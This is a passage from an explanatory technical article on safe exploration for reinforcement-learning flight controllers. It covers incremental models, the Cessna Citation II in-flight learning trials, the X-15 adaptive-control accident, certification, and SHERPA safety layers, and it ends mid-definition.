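# Safe exploration for reinforcement learning in aircraft flight control, and safety layers over learned policies

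## How a flight controller learns in the air, and why exploring is dangerous

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In flight control, the program is the controller, its actions are movements of the control surfaces, and it earns reward for flying the aircraft as commanded. Most such controllers learn in a simulator, but some learn on the aircraft during flight. These controllers have to try inputs whose effects they do not yet know, and some of those inputs could wreck the aircraft. This is the problem of safe exploration. One solution is a safety layer, which sits between the controller and the control surfaces, checks whether each command is safe, and changes those that fail the check.

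Engineers tested self-adjusting flight controllers on the X-15 research aircraft in the 1960s. Since the early 2000s, researchers have applied reinforcement learning to helicopters and business jets, nearly always in simulation.

### Why anyone wants a controller that learns in flight

A conventional flight control system relies on a model of the aircraft. Engineers tune simple linear controllers for many known combinations of speed and altitude, and the flight computer switches between them, which is called gain scheduling. This works well on an intact aircraft, but a jammed rudder or a coat of ice changes how the aircraft responds, so the tuning no longer fits. *Flight Testing Reinforcement-Learning-Based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws* (Konatala, Milz and colleagues, 2024) lists what makes control difficult after a failure: engineers can put little trust in the model, the response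 may be strongly nonlinear, and the controller has little time to recover the aircraft.

They have in mind loss of control in flight, an accident in which the aircraft leaves its normal range of flight conditions. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) ranks it as the biggest cause of fatal accidents over the last 20 years, at 32%. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) attributes six of the 31 fatal accidents between 2016 and 2025 to it. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted no such accident in 2025, for only the second time.

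These figures make a weaker case for learning controllers than they seem to. Airbus also reports that the rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents is 91% lower on the newest generation of jets than on the previous one. The newest jets have computers that block commands that would take the aircraft past its limits. The figure comes from a manufacturer, and newer jets differ in other ways too, but fixed limits probably already prevent many of these accidents in intact aircraft. The case for learning in flight is stronger for aircraft whose behaviour has changed.

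A designer can try to prepare for such changes in advance. Dally and van Kampen (2022), in *Soft Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning for Fault-Tolerant Flight Control*, trained a controller offline on a detailed simulation of a Cessna Citation 500 business jet, where a crash wastes only some computer time. The control rule does not change after training. In simulation, the controller completed a climbing turn at 40° of bank in six failure cases, including a rudder jammed at 15° and ailerons that were 70% less effective.

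Frozen controllers can work even when they were trained in a fairly inaccurate simulator. The one in *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) learned in a simulation with a programming error that made turning about twice as hard as it should have been, and it still intercepted virtual targets in real flight. The error was a lucky one, though, because the real aircraft turned more easily than the simulated one, whereas damage usually makes an aircraft harder to turn.

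Training offline also requires designers to choose which failures the controller will train on. *Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training a controller with control surfaces stuck at a handful of moderate positions. The designers left out more extreme positions, such as an aileron stuck at its stop, because the remaining surfaces might then have too little control authority to cope with wind. That choice is sensible for training, but an aileron can still jam at its stop in flight.

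Online learning means updating the controller from data gathered while it is controlling the aircraft. *Reinforcement Learning for Flight Control*, a Delft University of Technology thesis, reports a controller that learned a near-optimal way to fly a simulated Citation II without prior knowledge of its dynamics or offline training. The main weakness of online learning is its unreliability. Dally and van Kampen cite an earlier online learner of the same family that failed in 24% of runs once it also controlled the slower outer loops of longitudinal control. Some recent designs, including those in *Safe & Intelligent Control* and *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Reinforcement Learning for Fault-Tolerant Flight Control*, therefore start with a controller trained offline and use an online one to adapt it.

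### The terms, on one control surface

One of the tasks that Konatala and colleagues set their controller on a real Citation jet was to make the nose rise or fall at a commanded rate using only the elevator, the hinged surface on the tailplane. A simplified version of this task is enough to define everything needed here.

The *state* s is what the controller knows about the aircraft at a given moment. Here it consists of the pitch rate q, in degrees per second, and the angle of attack α, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The *action* a is the elevator deflection δ. The *reward* r is a number that scores each time step, and for a tracking task a natural choice is the squared error with a minus sign:

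r = −(q − q_commanded)²

Perfect tracking earns zero and everything else earns less. The *policy* is the rule that turns a state into an action. The *value* of a state is the total reward the controller can expect from there on if it keeps following its policy, with later rewards counting for less:

V(s) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ]

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Value matters because an action that helps at the next step can do harm later. For example, a hard elevator input may cancel the pitch-rate error at once but cause a large overshoot a moment later.

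Q-learning is the simplest method that appears in the cases. It keeps a table with one entry Q(s, a) for every combination of state and action, an estimate of the total reward that follows from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step the controller has seen a reward r and a new state s′, and it corrects one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

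The maximum is over all actions a′ available in the new state. The learning rate η sets how far the entry moves. It is usually written α, but in flight control α is the angle of attack. Suppose an entry is −5, the step gives a reward of −1, and the best entry in the new state is −2. With γ = 0.8 and η = 0.2, the new estimate is −1 + 0.8 × (−2) = −2.6, so the entry moves a fifth of the way there, to −4.52.

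A controller that always picked the action with the best entry would never test whether its low estimates for the other actions were right. It has to make some *exploratory inputs*, control movements that gain information about the aircraft as well as, or instead of, flying the task. In theory, Q-learning reaches the best policy only if it visits every combination of state and action repeatedly, including those any pilot would avoid.

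Tables also become impractical when states and actions vary continuously. Actor-critic methods replace the table with two function approximators, usually small neural networks. The actor is the policy, which maps the state to an elevator deflection, and the critic estimates value. After each step, the method compares the critic's estimate with the reward plus the estimate for the new state, adjusts the critic to shrink the difference, and then adjusts the actor towards actions with higher estimated value. Because both networks generalise from visited states to nearby ones, the controller needs far fewer visits than it would with a table, although it may still need too many for a single flight.

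### A small model, learned in seconds

What makes learning within one flight plausible is a shortcut. Instead of discovering the effect of every action separately, the controller estimates a local model of the aircraft as it flies. The aircraft's full dynamics are nonlinear, but over a few hundredths of a second they are close to a straight line, so a small change in state and a small change in control predict the next change in state:

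Δs(t+1) ≈ F Δs(t) + G Δa(t)

Here Δs(t+1) is s(t+1) − s(t), and the changes on the right are those since the previous time step. This is the *incremental model*. The matrix F describes how a change already under way carries on. G is the *control effectiveness*: how much, and in which direction, a control movement changes the aircraft's motion. *Lyapunov Function-guided Reinforcement Learning for Flight Control* (2025) writes the model out for the pitch example:

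α(t+1) ≈ α(t) + F₁[α(t) − α(t−1)] + G₁[q(t) − q(t−1)]

q(t+1) ≈ q(t) + F₂[q(t) − q(t−1)] + G₂[δ(t) − δ(t−1)]

The elevator appears only in the second line. It changes the pitch rate, which changes the angle of attack one step later. This delay causes trouble further on.

The controller finds F and G by recursive least squares, a way of fitting a straight line that takes in one measurement at a time. Feith (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Flight Control*, a Delft thesis that later cases draw on, sets out the steps. Stack the unknown entries of F and G into one matrix Θ, and the latest changes in state and control into one column X. Predict the next change in state as XᵀΘ, measure what the aircraft really did, and call the difference ε. Then correct:

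Θ ← Θ + ΛX ε / (k + XᵀΛX)

Λ ← (1/k) [ Λ − ΛXXᵀΛ / (k + XᵀΛX) ]

The matrix Λ records how uncertain the estimates still are and sets the size of the correction. The forgetting factor k, at or just below 1, controls how quickly older measurements lose influence.

Suppose the estimate of G₂ is −0.3, which means that one degree of elevator should lower the pitch rate by 0.3° per second at the next step. The elevator moves one degree from a steady state and the pitch rate drops by 0.5° per second, so the error is −0.2. If the uncertainty attached to G₂ is 1 and k is 1, the correction is half the error and the estimate becomes −0.4. The uncertainty falls to 0.5, so a second error of the same size would shift the estimate by only a third of that error. The estimate of F₂ does not change, because the pitch rate had been steady and the step gave no information about F₂.

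The same thing happens to G₂ when the elevator stays still. In smooth flight with little control movement there is nothing to learn from, yet the forgetting factor still multiplies Λ by 1/k at every step. With k = 0.99 and a hundred steps a second, the uncertainty grows 2.7-fold in one second of such flight, and the next gust can then change the estimates by a large amount. Learning also fails if the controller always moves the elevator in strict proportion to the change in pitch rate. The effect of the elevator then can't be separated from the motion already under way, so many different pairs of F and G fit the data equally well. The remedy is *persistent excitation*, which is input varied enough, for long enough, to identify the unknown parameters. In practice, this means deliberately shaking the aircraft a little.

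The actor depends directly on the result. Feith builds on incremental dual heuristic programming, an actor-critic method that Chan and van Kampen (2026) are still extending in *A Multi-step and Eligibility Trace Approach to Incremental Dual Heuristic Programming*. In this method, the critic estimates how value changes with each part of the state, and multiplying that estimate by G gives the direction in which to move the elevator. If G has the wrong sign, the actor quickly learns to move the elevator the wrong way. *Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty* (2026) notes that the quality of the identification limits the quality of the adaptation in this whole class of methods.

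### Inside the limits and already lost

The *flight envelope* is the range of speed, altitude, angle of attack, load factor and rates within which the aircraft may be flown. (Load factor is lift divided by weight, the "g" a passenger feels.) Some of the limits are aerodynamic. Above a certain angle of attack, the air no longer follows the wing's upper surface, lift drops and the aircraft stalls. Structural strength limits the load factor, and engine thrust limits the altitude. Feith points out that the limits also change, because a heavier aircraft stalls at a higher speed and damage can shrink the whole envelope. The *safe state space* is the set of states the learner must not leave, usually the flight envelope or a smaller set inside it.

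The smaller set is needed because an aircraft can be within its limits and still be unable to avoid exceeding them. Suppose the aircraft stalls at an angle of attack of 15° and is now at 14°, with the nose rising at 10° per second. If full nose-down elevator can reduce the pitch rate by 20° per second every second, stopping the rotation takes half a second. If the flight path hardly bends in that time, the angle of attack rises another 2.5° to 16.5°, so the aircraft stalls whatever the controller does. Checking one step ahead does not help either, because in the incremental model an elevator movement first affects the angle of attack two steps later.

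Dives work the same way on a larger scale. An aircraft descending at 30° and 150 metres per second, with a load factor limit of 2.5, needs roughly 200 metres of height to level out. If it is only 150 metres above the ground, it will either hit the ground or exceed the load its structure is built for, even if its speed, angle of attack and load factor are all within limits at that moment.

So the learner needs a boundary drawn further in. In the stall example, a rising nose adds q²/(2d) to the angle of attack before it stops, where d is the strongest nose-down deceleration the elevator can produce. The states that can still be saved are those with

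α + q²/(2d) ≤ 15°

This allows a pitch rate of 6.3° per second at 14° and 14.1° per second at 10°. If the controller may take any action inside this set but must apply full nose-down elevator at its edge, the aircraft never crosses the stall limit. A set that the aircraft, once inside, never leaves under the permitted actions is called a *forward invariant set*. Computing one for a real vehicle, with many states and uncertain aerodynamics, takes much more complex mathematics.

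The formula also depends on d, the control effectiveness. If damage halves d, the permitted pitch rate at 14° drops from 6.3 to 4.5° per second. Some states that were safe before the damage now lead to a stall, and the controller cannot identify them until it has re-estimated G.

### Why a penalty comes too late

Researchers commonly teach an agent to avoid danger by subtracting a large amount from its reward whenever it enters an unsafe state. This works in a simulator. Feith objects that the agent has to enter the state before it receives the penalty, and in flight, doing so even once may destroy the aircraft.

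Q-learning tables commonly start with every entry at zero. Rewards in the pitch example are never positive, so every action the controller has tried soon has an entry below zero, and untried actions look best, including the fatal ones. Suppose the aircraft reaches a state from which a crash is certain and receives a penalty of −100. With a learning rate of 0.2, the entry for the action it took there drops to −20. In the state before, a different elevator movement could still have saved the aircraft, but the entry for the action that led to the doomed state does not yet reflect the crash. Its update uses the *best* entry of the doomed state, where untried actions still stand at zero. The crash penalty starts to lower the earlier entry only after every available action has failed in the doomed state. A larger penalty does not change this. Neural networks reduce the problem by spreading a bad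 experience to similar states, but the controller still has to have the first bad experience.

A designer could train the controller in simulation, so that it incurs its penalties there, and then use what it learned in flight. This is again offline training, and it protects an aircraft that behaves like the simulated one. After damage, different states may be dangerous.

Whatever its learning rule, a controller cannot determine from flight data alone how the aircraft will respond to a larger input than it has tried. Two aircraft can respond identically to every input so far, yet one may recover from the next, larger input while the other stalls. Feith therefore concludes that anyone who restricts exploration has to supply outside knowledge, which can be a list of limits, a model of the aircraft, a bound on that model's error, or a controller already known to be safe. Claims to need no such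 knowledge warrant scrutiny. Feith describes the thesis's own method as requiring no prior knowledge of the controller or the environment, but it does use some, though much less than a full model. The algorithm receives the aircraft's limits in advance, and the simulations do not start near failure states.

When the bound on the model's error is wide, a cautious design has to forbid every action that would be unsafe for any aircraft within the bound, including some that would be safe on the real one. Such a design is called *conservative*, and it keeps the learner from ever trying those safe actions.

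Designers have used outside knowledge in several ways to make exploration safer. A safety layer predicts where the learner's *proposed action* would lead and, if that is unsafe, sends the controls the nearest safe action instead. A time step counts as an *intervention* when the *executed action* differs from the proposed one in this way. Where there are only a few possible actions, the designer can mask the forbidden ones so that the learner chooses from the rest. The controller can also keep a *backup*, a sequence of control actions found in advance that returns the aircraft to states known to be safe, and explore only while it has one. Or the designer can restrict the learner to safe controllers, for instance by letting it adjust the settings of a cautious controller within bounds that keep the aircraft stable. This requires such a controller, and there may not be one after serious damage.

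## Learning in flight on a Cessna Citation: what the exploratory inputs did

In November 2022 and August 2023, engineers from the German Aerospace Center (DLR) and Delft University of Technology flew a Cessna Citation II business jet from Rotterdam with a reinforcement learning controller and none of these automatic safeguards. The controller had no model of the aircraft and no offline training, so it had to learn from its own control movements how to follow a commanded pitch rate or roll rate. Konatala, Milz and colleagues (2024), in *Flight Testing Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws*, report 21 trials. The controller missed its specifications in five, and in two of those it first moved the elevator the wrong way.

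### How the controller turned data into commands

The engineers used incremental approximate dynamic programming (iADP), which builds on the incremental model and recursive least squares. The least-squares step re-estimated F and G 1,000 times a second. For pitch, the model covers pitch rate and angle of attack. For roll, it covers roll rate, yaw rate and sideslip, the sideways angle between the nose and the oncoming air.

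The controller counts costs instead of rewards, so lower is better. For pitch, one time step costs

c = W(q − q_commanded)² + Rδ²

The first term penalises tracking error and the second penalises large elevator deflections. Konatala, Müller and colleagues (2024) give nominal weights of W = 50 and R = 1 in *Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control*.

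The *cost-to-go* is value expressed in costs. Where an actor-critic method would estimate it with a neural network, iADP assumes that it has a quadratic shape:

V(X) = XᵀPX

Here X is the state with the commanded rate appended, and P is a matrix to be learned. If X were just the tracking error e, the cost-to-go would be the parabola Pe², and P would set how steeply it rises. Learning the few entries of P takes far less data than training a neural network, which matters when a whole trial lasts about 100 seconds. However, a quadratic approximates the cost-to-go well only close to the intended flight path.

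To find P, the controller uses the same reasoning as Q-learning. The cost-to-go now should equal the cost of this step plus the discounted cost-to-go from the next state X′, which the incremental model predicts:

XᵀP_new X = c + γX′ᵀP_old X′

The controller already has every value on the right-hand side, so each time step supplies one equation for P_new. It collects these equations over a window of flight and solves them together by least squares. The matrix arithmetic takes a lot of computation, so this part ran only 20 times a second. The discount factor γ was nominally 0.4, so a cost five steps ahead counts for about 1% of an immediate one. This short horizon makes the result less sensitive to model errors.

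Last comes the control update. The controller picks the elevator change with the lowest predicted cost. Since the model is linear and the costs are quadratic, a formula gives the answer directly and there is no need for an actor network:

Δδ = −(R + γGᵀPG)⁻¹ [Rδ + γGᵀPX + γGᵀPFΔX]

In the earlier pitch example, one degree of elevator lowers the pitch rate by 0.3° per second, so G = −0.3. If P is 50, the elevator is at zero, and the pitch rate is steady at 1° per second below the command, the formula with tracking error e in place of X gives −6/2.8, or −2.1° of elevator. This negative deflection pitches the nose up and raises the pitch rate by 0.64° per second, closing almost two thirds of the gap in one step.

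Konatala and colleagues erased everything the controller had learned after each trial, so "no prior knowledge" is a fair description of F, G and P at the start of a trial. It is not a fair description of the settings, because the designers tuned the forgetting factor, the discount factor and the weights on a detailed simulation of the same aircraft. They also made W vary with dynamic pressure, the pressure of the oncoming air.

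The cost function does not refer to the flight envelope, and the controller had no defined safe state space to stay inside. It gets no penalty for a high angle of attack, or for a steep bank as long as the roll rate is right. Konatala and colleagues report that this is why it left a residual attitude angle at the end of manoeuvres. They also left airspeed and altitude out of the state, so the controller could not cope with large changes in either.

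### Shaking the aircraft on purpose

At the start of a trial, the controller had no information about G, so it could not choose useful commands. For the first 20 to 25 seconds, the computer therefore moved the controls in a fixed sequence while the controller received data without issuing commands.

For pitch, this sequence was the *3211 manoeuvre*. The elevator goes one way for three units of time, the other way for two, and then one unit each way. The long steps excite slow motions and the short steps excite fast ones, and engineers can shift the range of motions excited by changing the length of the unit. Earlier identification flights had shown that the 3211 works well on the Citation. For roll, the engineers later used *doublets*, in which a surface moves one way and then equally far the other way.

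Once the controller had taken over, a small sine wave was added to its commands to keep the estimates current. Konatala and colleagues list a nominal forgetting factor of 0.99593 for pitch, so at 1,000 updates a second, data lose most of their influence after a quarter of a second. Without any control movement, the uncertainty in G would grow about 59-fold every second.

A single sine wave is a weak form of persistent excitation. In steady conditions, it makes every signal in a linear system a sine wave at the same frequency, and such data can determine only two unknowns per equation. Each equation in the pitch model has three unknowns when all the entries of F and G are free, so the rest of the information has to come from manoeuvring.

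### The 21 trials

In the first ten trials, the engineers used *sequential learning*. The controller identified the model and froze it, learned P and froze it, then tried to follow a test command with both fixed. In trial 3, the first with a good result, the 3211 input ran for 20 seconds. The controller then closed the loop and followed a practice command for 40 seconds, and in the last five seconds it computed P from the preceding 20 seconds of data. The test ran from 60 to 100 seconds.

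The other eleven trials used *continuous learning*. After the first 20 seconds or so, the controller kept updating the model, P and its commands together until the end of the trial.

| Trial | Axis | Learning | What happened | Met specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *November 2022* | | | | |
| 1 | Pitch | Sequential | Oscillating response; model predictions converged | Yes |
| 2 | Pitch | Sequential | Wrong signs in the model; abnormal flight condition | No |
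| 3 | Pitch | Sequential | First success; slight elevator oscillation | Yes |
| 4 | Pitch | Sequential | Wrong signs in the model; inverted commands | No |
| 5 | Pitch | Sequential | Better tracking; more elevator oscillation | Yes |
| 6 | Pitch | Sequential | Decent tracking despite high prediction error | Yes |
| 7 | Roll | Sequential | Oscillating response; high prediction error | No |
| 8 | Roll | Sequential | Left level flight after model learning | No |
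| *August 2023* | | | | |
| 9 | Pitch | Sequential | Oscillating response; model learning too short | Yes |
| 10 | Roll | Sequential | Left level flight after controller training | No |
| 11 | Pitch | Continuous | Decent tracking | Yes |
| 12 | Pitch | Continuous | Better tracking | Yes |
| 13 | Roll | Continuous | First success in roll | Yes |
| 14 | Roll | Continuous | Good tracking | Yes |
| 15 | Pitch | Continuous | Decent tracking | Yes |
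| 16–18 | Roll | Continuous | Repeatable results in the normal configuration | Yes |
| 19 | Roll | Continuous | Landing gear down; stable learning | Yes |
| 20 | Roll | Continuous | Flaps at 15°; stable learning | Yes |
| 21 | Roll | Continuous | Flaps at 40°; slightly oscillating | Yes |

The last column is a lenient measure. Konatala and colleagues mark a trial with a tick if the response "aligned with the design specifications", but they set no numerical threshold. Trials 1 and 9 received ticks despite oscillating, while trial 7 oscillated and failed. The verification paper includes a specification for steady-state error, rise time and overshoot, but lists it among those the team did not test. A tick therefore means roughly that the aircraft followed the command, though it may have oscillated while doing so.

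Five of the ten sequential trials failed, and none of the eleven continuous ones did. If the five failures had fallen at random among the 21 trials, all of them would have landed in the sequential group only about once in 80 times. But the difference may not come from the switch to continuous trials, because the sequential trials all came first, and before the continuous ones began the engineers had replaced the identification manoeuvre for roll and learned how long each phase had to last. Eleven trials are also too few to show that the failure rate is low, since a controller that fails in 24% of trials has a 5% chance of getting through eleven without a failure.

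### The elevator that moved the wrong way

In trials 2 and 4, the controller's model had the wrong sign in G at the end of the 3211. Pushing the elevator's trailing edge down lowers the nose, but the model predicted that this would raise the nose. The controller then froze this model and began to fly with it.

In the worked example, if the estimate of G is +0.3 instead of −0.3, the formula gives +2.1° of elevator instead of −2.1°. The pitch rate, which was 1° per second too low, is then 1.64° per second too low. The controller responds to the larger error with a further 2.8° in the same direction, if we ignore the small correction for motion already under way. According to the model, each step should reduce the error, but it actually increases it.

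The wrong model also corrupted P, which Konatala and colleagues found was no longer positive definite, so the estimated cost-to-go became negative for some states. The controller uses the command at which the predicted cost stops changing. If P is positive definite, that command has the lowest predicted cost, but otherwise it can have the highest.

Konatala and colleagues suspect that sensor noise and delays made the signs flip. Pitch rate readings from the inertial sensors arrive about 15 milliseconds late and angle of attack readings from the air-data boom about 100 milliseconds late, while readings of the control surfaces arrive almost at once. At 1,000 updates a second, the model can therefore pair a change in pitch rate with an elevator movement from about 15 steps later. During flights of a different controller on the same aircraft in 2017, the crew also found noise at about 10 hertz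 in the boom's signals and traced it to the boom's own vibration (in 't Veld, Mulder and Looye, 2018, *Flight Tests on fault-tolerant autopilot control laws in laboratory aircraft Citation II*).

The forgetting factor probably made things worse. At the nominal setting, about 98% of the weight in the model falls on the last second of data. If the November flights used a similar value, the controller froze a model based almost entirely on the end of the manoeuvre and discarded most of the 20 seconds of excitation before it. This would fit the engineers' finding that when to freeze the model was a key parameter.

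The simulations before the flights could hardly have revealed the problem, because it lay in the measurements and the team had no accurate models of the Citation's sensors. In simulation, they had searched for the worst-case aircraft by varying its mass distribution, damping and control effectiveness, the last by up to 10%.

With continuous learning, the estimates of G still varied a great deal in the later trials, but the controller was able to fly the aircraft. A plausible reason is that a wrong-way command is an excellent exploratory input. In the example, the model predicts that the pitch rate will rise by 0.64° per second, but it falls by that amount instead. With the uncertainty at 1 and no forgetting, recursive least squares moves the estimate of G from +0.3 to −0.19 in one step, which restores the correct sign. Under sequential learning, the aircraft's response provided the same evidence,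 but the controller had stopped learning from it.

Konatala and colleagues suggest running the model at a lower frequency or penalising estimates with the wrong sign. The second remedy slightly weakens the claim that the method needs no prior knowledge, but it seems worthwhile. Engineers already know which way an elevator pitches an aircraft, and damage is much more likely to weaken a control surface than to reverse its effect.

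### How the roll trials left level flight

All three sequential trials in roll failed. In the first two, the engineers moved the ailerons in a 3211, and the aircraft did not respond symmetrically. This is at least partly because a 3211 with equal deflections holds the ailerons one way for four units of time and the other way for three. A steady aileron deflection produces a roughly steady roll rate, so the extra unit leaves the aircraft banked.

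An elevator 3211 does less harm because the Citation is stable in pitch and tends to return to its original angle of attack. In roll it has a slow instability, the *spiral mode*, which makes a banked Citation gradually bank further unless corrected. By the time the controller took over, the error was already too large.

For trial 10, the engineers switched to doublets, which spend equal time in each direction, and shortened the phases. The aircraft stayed level through the identification and the model predicted well. But the controller froze P before it had converged, so the aircraft then rolled away from level flight. The engineers had to choose between letting the aircraft drift during a long experiment and giving the controller too little time to learn in a short one. Continuous learning avoided this trade-off because the controller could steer while its estimates were still improving.

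### Curiosity against sensitivity

The same control movements were needed both to identify the aircraft's dynamics and to fly it. Konatala and colleagues call the resulting conflict a trade-off between curiosity and sensitivity.

The forgetting factor, which sets the length of the controller's memory, involves a tradeoff. A short memory lets the controller detect changes in the aircraft quickly, but gusts and bursts of sensor noise look like changes too. A long memory averages out the noise, but the controller may then rely on an outdated model of the aircraft. Stronger sensor filtering also removes more noise, but it adds delay, which is one suspected cause of the wrong-sign failures. A larger sine wave would improve the estimates but make the flight rougher.

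Raising the weight on tracking error has a related effect. In trial 5, it improved tracking but also increased elevator oscillation. As a partial remedy, Konatala and colleagues suggest varying the forgetting factor during flight, so that the controller forgets quickly only when there is something new to learn.

### When the aircraft changed

The last five trials of August 2023 tested whether the controller could handle different aircraft configurations. The pilots flew two trials in the normal configuration, one with the landing gear down, one with the flaps at 15°, and one with the flaps at 40°. Each time, they set the configuration, trimmed the aircraft for steady flight, and then engaged the controller.

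The controller followed the roll command in all five configurations, and its parameters changed with the configuration. P differed most from its normal values when the flaps were at 40°, as expected. The estimates of G varied too much for the engineers to compare them easily. The trials show that the same settings work on several versions of the Citation, but they did not test recovery from a sudden change, because the controller started from scratch each time and never had to replace an outdated model.

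The team took that step in December 2023, in 15 further trials that Konatala and colleagues describe. In six of them, the pilots moved the landing gear or flaps while the controller was flying and learning. The controller coped when they lowered and raised the gear, and in three trials when they extended the flaps to 15° and retracted them. It failed in both trials in which they extended the flaps further, to 40°.

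These were the only two failures in 26 trials after the switch to continuous learning. The controller had flown twice before with the flaps at 40°, but the pilots had set them beforehand. It could therefore learn to fly the aircraft in that configuration, but it could not keep up with the change. Real damage could be harder to handle, because flaps take several seconds to extend and the pilots can retract them, whereas a control surface can jam or break off suddenly and the pilots cannot reverse it. The team has not yet tested the controller with an engine failure, or checked its learning against turbulence and wind.

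### What protected the aircraft

The Citation's pilots and hardware protected it. The experimental computer moves the control surfaces through the autopilot's motors, which drive the control cables through friction clutches. If the computer commands something dangerous, the pilots can overpower it by hand or disconnect it with a switch, after which the aircraft flies as an ordinary Citation.

The certifying authorities approved this arrangement without approving any control software. According to in 't Veld and colleagues, the operator made its case with simulations and flight tests. The simulations indicated that the worst failure was a *hardover*, a sudden full deflection, on all three axes at once, with roll and yaw in the same direction and the nose going down. Test pilots then showed in flight, across the whole range of speeds and altitudes, that they could recover from simultaneous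 hardovers. An untested learner could therefore go on board because the crew already knew how to recover from its most extreme command. A controller can also endanger the aircraft by oscillating, and the crew has to recognise this before the motion builds up.

Konatala and colleagues added several precautions of their own:

- The controller worked on one axis at a time. During a pitch trial the ailerons and rudder stayed at their trimmed positions, and during a roll trial the elevator did.
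- The computer generated every command itself, and the commands amounted to a few degrees per second. The engineers agreed the size of the test area with the pilots beforehand, which limited how long a trial could last.
- On the ground, they checked that the control surfaces moved in the right direction and that the computer could keep up. They had also planned to run the flight computer against a simulated aircraft, but could not connect the model in time.
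- In the air, they first ran the model learning alone, then added the controller training, and tested the full controller only after examining the data from both.
- An engineer watched a *model watchdog*, a live display of the predicted and measured states, and could call for an intervention if they drew apart.

The watchdog deserves some scepticism, because the pitch rate barely changes in a thousandth of a second and even a model that predicts no change will look accurate. A wrong sign in G could go unnoticed for the same reason. The trials also suggest that prediction error is a poor guide to control, since trial 6 tracked decently with a high prediction error and trial 10 failed with good predictions. A display of the sign of G and the state of P would probably have given better warning, and the engineers propose monitoring P. An automatic safety layer that relied on the same learned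 model, like the one tested later on a simulated Citation, would have used the same wrong sign.

These arrangements kept the aircraft safe in every trial, including the seven that failed. But they only limited the effects of bad commands after the controller had issued them, and they depended on the aircraft being undamaged. The engineers intend the controller for use after an aircraft failure, when a pilot who disconnects it would have to take over a damaged aircraft that may be hard to fly by hand.

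### The X-15 accident

An adaptive flight controller was involved in a fatal accident, although it did not use reinforcement learning. The third X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft, carried the MH-96, a controller that adjusted its own *gain*, the strength of its response to an error. It raised the gain until the control surfaces began to oscillate slightly, then lowered it, so it always worked close to instability. The system flew 65 times, and pilots rated it highly, especially during re-entry. On 15 November 1967, an electrical disturbance degraded the controls during the climb, and the aircraft drifted off its heading. As it descended from its peak altitude, it entered a spin at Mach 5. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, by Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, recounts that the pilot recovered from the spin into an upside-down dive, but the controller then began to oscillate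 and prevented any further recovery. The aircraft broke apart at about 65,000 feet. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), large control signals could hide the oscillation that the gain adjuster relied on, so that it raised the gain when it should have lowered it. The same tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, and once pitch commands had driven them to their maximum speed, they could not respond to roll commands as well. Dydek and colleagues reproduced much of the sequence in simulation by removing 80% of the effectiveness of one control surface. In the same simulated failure, their modern adaptive controller, which takes the limits of the actuators into account, recovered.

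### What certification would require

Regulators have not yet dealt with controllers like this one. Konatala and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the US Federal Aviation Administration had certified no adaptive flight control system for use in national airspace, though one of their sources for this dates from 2005. They also noted that guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) covered machine learning that assists people or works alongside them, but not more autonomous systems.

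EASA has since proposed extending its guidance to reinforcement learning and to the more autonomous systems it calls Level 3, in a third issue of its concept paper on artificial intelligence. Its formal rule-making is further behind. The detailed specifications it put out for consultation in 2025 cover supervised and unsupervised learning, with reinforcement learning to follow later, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*.

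Even if rules for reinforcement learning existed, they would not settle whether to approve a controller that learns in flight. Most reinforcement learning controllers stop learning before they fly, so an authority can examine the finished control law. The Citation's controller kept learning in the air, so the control law that flew the last minute of a trial did not exist at takeoff. An authority would have to approve the learning process and every control law it might produce.

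CS-25, the European certification code for large aeroplanes, requires a catastrophic failure to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. *The Development of a Civilian Fly by Wire Flight Control System* applied the same figure to a fly-by-wire project under JAR-25, the forerunner of that code. The 36 Citation trials amount to roughly an hour of flight. Demonstrating the required rate with 95% confidence by flying alone would take about three billion hours without a catastrophic failure.

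However, the target applies to the whole aircraft, not just the learner. The learner could fail fairly often if something simpler and more reliable always caught the failure in time, as the pilots and the clutches did on the Citation.

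## Exploring only where a way back is known: SHERPA and OptiSHERPA

The Citation's pilots could react to a bad command only after the controller had issued it. A safety layer has to stop the command beforehand, so it needs a way to tell which commands are bad. For this, Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008) proposed a safety function, which rates how safe a state is, and a backup policy, which leads the system from a critical state back to a safe one. Engineers may have neither for a damaged aircraft. Mannucci, van Kampen and colleagues (2015) therefore introduced *SHERPA* (Safety Handling Exploration with Risk Perception Algorithm), which searches for a new backup at each decision. A later version, OptiSHERPA, is for vehicles with more complex dynamics.

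### What the algorithm has to know

SHERPA needs a model with known error bounds, but the model does not have to be accurate. For example, the designer might not know the control effectiveness exactly but must know two values that it lies between. The model then predicts a range of next states, which must contain the true next state.

The algorithm also has to detect danger at a short distance. A drone, for example, might have a sensor that gives a simple yes-or-no warning within 2.5 metres of a wall. If there is no warning, the algorithm adds every state within sensor range to its *known safe set*. If there is a warning, at least one state in range is fatal, but the warning does not identify which.

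Finally, it keeps a list of the states the vehicle has visited, starting from one where it perceives no danger. In *A novel approach with safety metrics for real-time exploration of uncertain environments*, Mannucci, van Kampen and colleagues (2016) also assume that the model's bounds and the fatal states do not change. That is a strong assumption for an aircraft that may suffer damage or pick up ice.

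### One decision, step by step

Pollack (2019), in *Safe Curriculum Learning for Primary Flight Control*, a Delft thesis that builds on SHERPA, sets out the check. The learner proposes an action, and the bounded model gives the range of states it may lead to. If any part of that range lies outside the known safe set, the algorithm refuses the action. Otherwise it searches for a short backup that starts from that range. Every state the vehicle might pass through on the way has to be in the known safe set, and every state x it might end in has to satisfy the *closeness condition* for some visited state x_p:

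|x − x_p| ≤ ε

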